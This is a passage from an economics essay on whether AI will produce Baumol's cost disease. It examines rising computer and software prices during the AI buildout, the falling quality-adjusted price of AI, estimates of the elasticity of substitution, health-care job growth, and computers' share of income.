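The longer record is similar. Since 2017, the sector's output has risen by 88% and its price has fallen by about 7%, so its value added in dollars has grown by around 74%, compared with about 60% for GDP in dollars. The sector that most resembles Baumol's fast-improving factory has therefore become a larger part of the economy.

This could mean that the elasticity for the sector's products is above one. But demand may also have grown for reasons unrelated to price. People want more digital services as they get richer, and the pandemic moved much of their work and entertainment online. Some of the recent growth may not come from customers, because national accountants can count the software and research that a firm produces for itself as investment. An AI company's spending on developing a model can therefore add to the sector's output before anyone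 pays to use the model.

Evidence from other industries is also hard to interpret. Highfill and Samuels divided 61 private industries by how much they used AI, then compared price changes in 2022 and 2023 with earlier trends. Relative to the other industries, prices in the quarter that used AI most rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than they otherwise would have. Labor's share of costs also fell more in those industries.

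Automation would produce this pattern, but AI is unlikely to be the main cause. Few American businesses used AI in those two years. The inflation surge after the pandemic also raised the prices of food, fuel and goods especially sharply, so software companies and banks would have raised their prices less than farms and factories even without AI. Highfill and Samuels say that their results don't establish cause and effect.

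### Why computers became more expensive

Computer prices have recently risen, whereas Baumol's explanation predicts that they would fall. A Minneapolis Fed study, described in The News International's *AI hardware demand adds 0.4% to US inflation* (2026), attributes more of the rise to demand from AI than to tariffs. Schwab's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (2026) gives the figures for software and storage.

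| US prices | Earlier trend | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video and information processing equipment | −6.5% a year, 2015–19 | +12.2% through July |
| Software and accessories for consumers | Mostly falling for decades | +17% in the year to June |
| Storage devices, at the factory | | +32% in the year to June |

Computer prices have risen mostly because of a shortage of chips. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that four large technology companies were expected to invest $720 billion in 2026, mainly in data centers. JPMorgan Chase estimated that some memory chips would cost up to 400% more by the end of 2026 than in 2024. In June, Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15–25% and blamed AI data centers' demand for memory and storage.

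Computer prices have risen because demand has outgrown what factories can supply. If computers had become harder to make, companies would have bought fewer of them, but they are buying many more. The price rise does not contradict Baumol, whose predictions concern the goods that a technology makes easier to produce. Memory chips are an input to AI, and nobody claims that AI has yet made them much easier to manufacture.

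David Kelly, a strategist at J.P. Morgan quoted by Fortune (2026), argues that spending on AI is raising prices because it has arrived before the productivity gains. The boom could therefore hide Baumol's pattern for a few years, until chipmakers have built more factories or data-center construction slows. Horwich (2026) of the Minneapolis Fed likewise says in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that AI may eventually lower inflation, but there is no sign of this yet.

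### Why software became more expensive

Rising software prices are harder for Baumol's theory to explain, since AI now writes a lot of code and should be making software cheaper to produce. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) examines the sudden rise in the official price index for consumer software. After falling an average of 5.3% a year for 25 years, the index rose about 20% between November 2025 and March 2026, an annualized rate of 73%.

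Some of this rise came from computer accessories. The statisticians who measure consumer prices put flash drives and blank discs in the same category as software, and the price of popular flash drives rose about 70% in those four months. Without the accessories, the annualized increase would be 52% instead of 73%.

The index also ignores improvements in the software. A spreadsheet program that now includes an AI assistant may cost more because it does more. Barbarino and colleagues compared successive versions of three leading families of AI models on 117 test results and found an average improvement of 39% over roughly the same four months. They assumed that only part of this improvement reached ordinary consumer software.

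| Adjustment | Annualized rise in the index |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Without flash drives and discs | 52% |
| Also assuming a quarter of AI's improvement reached consumers | 22% |
| Also assuming half of AI's improvement reached consumers | 1% |

Even the assumption of a quarter implies that consumer software became about 10% better in four months, which seems high for someone who uses a spreadsheet to keep a household budget. Quality-adjusted prices probably rose, though by much less than the official figure.

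Cheaper code doesn't guarantee cheaper software. A company that adds an AI assistant to its product has to pay for computing whenever a customer uses it, so its costs can rise even as its programmers get faster. It can also keep the savings from faster programming as profit. Fortune reports that companies have used new AI features as a pretext for large increases in subscription prices. Baumol's model has no profits, and its prices follow labor costs exactly. But in an industry with little competition, prices could fall much later than costs.

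### The falling price of AI itself

The price of AI has fallen, as Baumol's theory predicts. In the estimate by Bontadini and colleagues described earlier, the price relative to what the leading models can do fell 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026. Posted prices per token can mislead without this adjustment, because a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens to finish a task (Federal Reserve 2026).

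Spending on AI has nonetheless risen sharply. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

Bontadini and colleagues show how economists could use these two facts to estimate the elasticity. In a simple model where AI and labor are the only inputs,

spending on AI / spending on labor = constant × (wage / price of AI)^(σ−1)

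where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor. Suppose wages rise 4% a year while the price of AI falls 38.5%. The ratio of wages to the price of AI then rises by 69% a year. If σ is 0.5, spending on AI relative to labor should fall by about 23% a year, and if σ is 1.5, it should rise by 30%. Spending has risen, so AI looks like a substitute for labor with an elasticity above one.

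But the formula assumes that firms have fully adjusted to current prices, while most have only begun to use AI. Spending on a new product starts at zero, so at first it can only rise. A firm that buys its first AI subscription is discovering a new product as well as responding to a lower price. So we can't infer from the rise in spending so far whether AI's share will keep growing once most firms use it.

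The accounts may also lead to underestimates of the elasticity. A law firm's AI usage fees count as running costs, so a measure of its capital alone would miss most of its AI. A few companies also do most of the investing, so a national estimate may mainly describe how those companies operate.

### Jobs in health care

In Baumol's model, jobs move to sectors with slow productivity growth, such as health care, and employment data seem to show this shift clearly. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that since the end of 2023, employment in health and social care has grown three to four times faster than total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan. The sector's share of all jobs is approaching 14–15%.

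However, Haver Analytics attributes most of the recent growth to ageing populations and to treatment backlogs linked to long COVID. An older population needs more nurses whether or not software companies become more productive. AI could explain the shift only if it were releasing large numbers of workers from other sectors, and there is little sign of that. Even if the information sector lost 3% of its workers in a year, that would be fewer than 100,000 people in a workforce of about 160 million.

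Baumol's mechanism may still be at work, but more slowly, as it was long before AI. The job figures can't distinguish its effect from that of an ageing population, because both lead hospitals to hire more people.

Each year's shift also slows growth very little. Suppose health care's share of jobs rises by a third of a percentage point a year, its productivity never improves, and productivity elsewhere grows 2% a year. National growth then falls by less than 0.01 percentage points each year. The drag reaches 0.2 points after 30 years, close to the average drag that Duernecker and colleagues found for the period since 1949.

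Their accounting method also separates out a second effect. If a new health worker produces 40% less value than the average worker, moving a third of a percent of the workforce into health care immediately lowers output per worker by about 0.13%. This loss comes from health care's low output per worker, whereas Baumol was concerned with the slow growth of that output, and it stops when workers stop moving into health care.

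Health care may be improving more than the statistics show. When a hospital uses AI to shorten waiting times or prevent mistakes, patients benefit, but statisticians struggle to count such improvements as output because health services often have no market price.

### The income share of computers

Computers allow a longer test than AI because they have been getting cheaper for more than half a century. Jones and Tonetti track the share of income in US private business that goes to the owners of computers as a return on their investment. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. Since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0%, even though businesses now have far more computing power.

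Jones and Tonetti point out that we would expect this if the elasticity of substitution is below one. It is some of the best evidence for Baumol's pattern in a digital technology. The rise in the 1990s is also a reason not to assume that AI's share will keep growing. An economist in 2000 would have seen prices falling and the share rising, as with AI today, and might have concluded that computers would take up more and more of the economy.

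The size of the fall in computers' share of income, from 4.3% to 3.0%, is harder to reconcile with the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. If computing had become ten times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000, a fall of about 9% a year, and computers had kept doing the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut their share to about 0.9%. Under the same assumptions, a fall to 3.0% implies an elasticity of roughly 0.85.

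But computers also took on new tasks, including much of shopping, banking, navigation and office work. Each new use raised their share of income, while falling prices lowered it. An elasticity of 0.3 with many new uses could produce the same 3.0% as an elasticity of 0.85 with none. The figure is therefore good evidence that cheaper computing didn't raise the share by itself, but we can't reliably infer the exact elasticity from it.

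Computing also includes software, and Bontadini and colleagues note that the income share of software-related assets has been rising. If businesses have shifted some of their spending from computers to software, the share of computing as a whole has fallen less than the share of computers, or may not have fallen at all.

### Estimates for capital and labor

Most published research measures something slightly different, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Jones and Tonetti cite three sources. Gechert and co-authors (2022) combined the results of many earlier studies and argued for an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated 0.5 to 0.7, and Young (2025) estimated about 0.4 to 0.5.

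| Substitution between | Elasticity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labor | 0.3 | Gechert and co-authors |
| Capital and labor | 0.4–0.5 | Young |
| Capital and labor | 0.5–0.7 | Oberfield and Raval |
| Tasks | 0.3 (assumed) | Jones and Tonetti |
| Goods and services | 0.27 | Duernecker and colleagues |
| Fast-growing and slow-growing services | 1.03 | Duernecker and colleagues |

All three estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below one, but they don't directly measure how tasks or sectors substitute for one another. Suppose a hotel's wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, while people and machines keep doing the same tasks. The hotel has little reason to change how much of each it uses, because faster check-ins can't make up for uncleaned rooms. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.3, machinery per worker rises by about 3%.

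But higher wages may also lead the hotel to replace its receptionists with check-in kiosks, and its machinery per worker might then rise by 6%. An economist who saw only the total would estimate an elasticity of about 0.6, even though the tasks are still as hard to substitute for one another as before, because a machine has replaced a person within one of them.

The elasticity between capital and labor is therefore an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, and Jones and Tonetti use this to justify choosing a value at the low end of the estimates. But the limit still allows a wide range of values. Their formula gives a 19% gain from automating all mental work at an elasticity of 0.3 and a 158% gain at 0.7, and both elasticities lie within the range of published estimates.

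The capital–labor estimates are even less informative about sectors, because they concern choices like whether a hotel buys kiosks, which depends on the hotel's technology and costs. Baumol's argument about sectors rests on what consumers want, such as whether a family spends its savings from cheaper software on more software or on a holiday. The estimates by Duernecker and colleagues suggest that these consumer choices differ greatly between kinds of goods.

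In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) estimated how much Baumol's effect could reduce the gains from AI. They projected gains for 65 US industries, with the largest in knowledge-intensive services, and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Baumol's effect reduces the total only slightly if consumers substitute easily enough between sectors, or if workers and capital can move freely between them. The reduction could be larger if consumers buy goods and services in roughly fixed proportions and displaced office workers can't become nurses or builders.

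### Why past elasticities may not fit AI

Published elasticities describe how businesses and consumers responded in the past, with the technology they had. A cheaper loom did not help a bookkeeper, but the same AI model can write, translate, program and answer customers. If it can switch tasks almost as easily as a person can, businesses can use it for whatever work limits their output.

Past studies also mostly observed modest price changes. A firm may change very little when its wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, but it may rebuild its business around a service that falls to a hundredth of its old price. Economists usually assume that the elasticity is the same for small and large changes because this simplifies the mathematics, but they have little evidence that it holds for changes this large.

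Bontadini and colleagues point out that estimates made while firms are still reorganising understate how far they will eventually substitute AI for labor.

These arguments suggest a higher elasticity for AI, but it could also be lower. People and firms will probably start by giving AI the tasks where it most easily replaces human work. The remaining tasks would then be those where customers and employers find AI a poor substitute, such as calming a frightened patient or taking legal responsibility for a decision. An elasticity estimated while AI was taking over the easily replaced tasks would be too high for the remaining ones.
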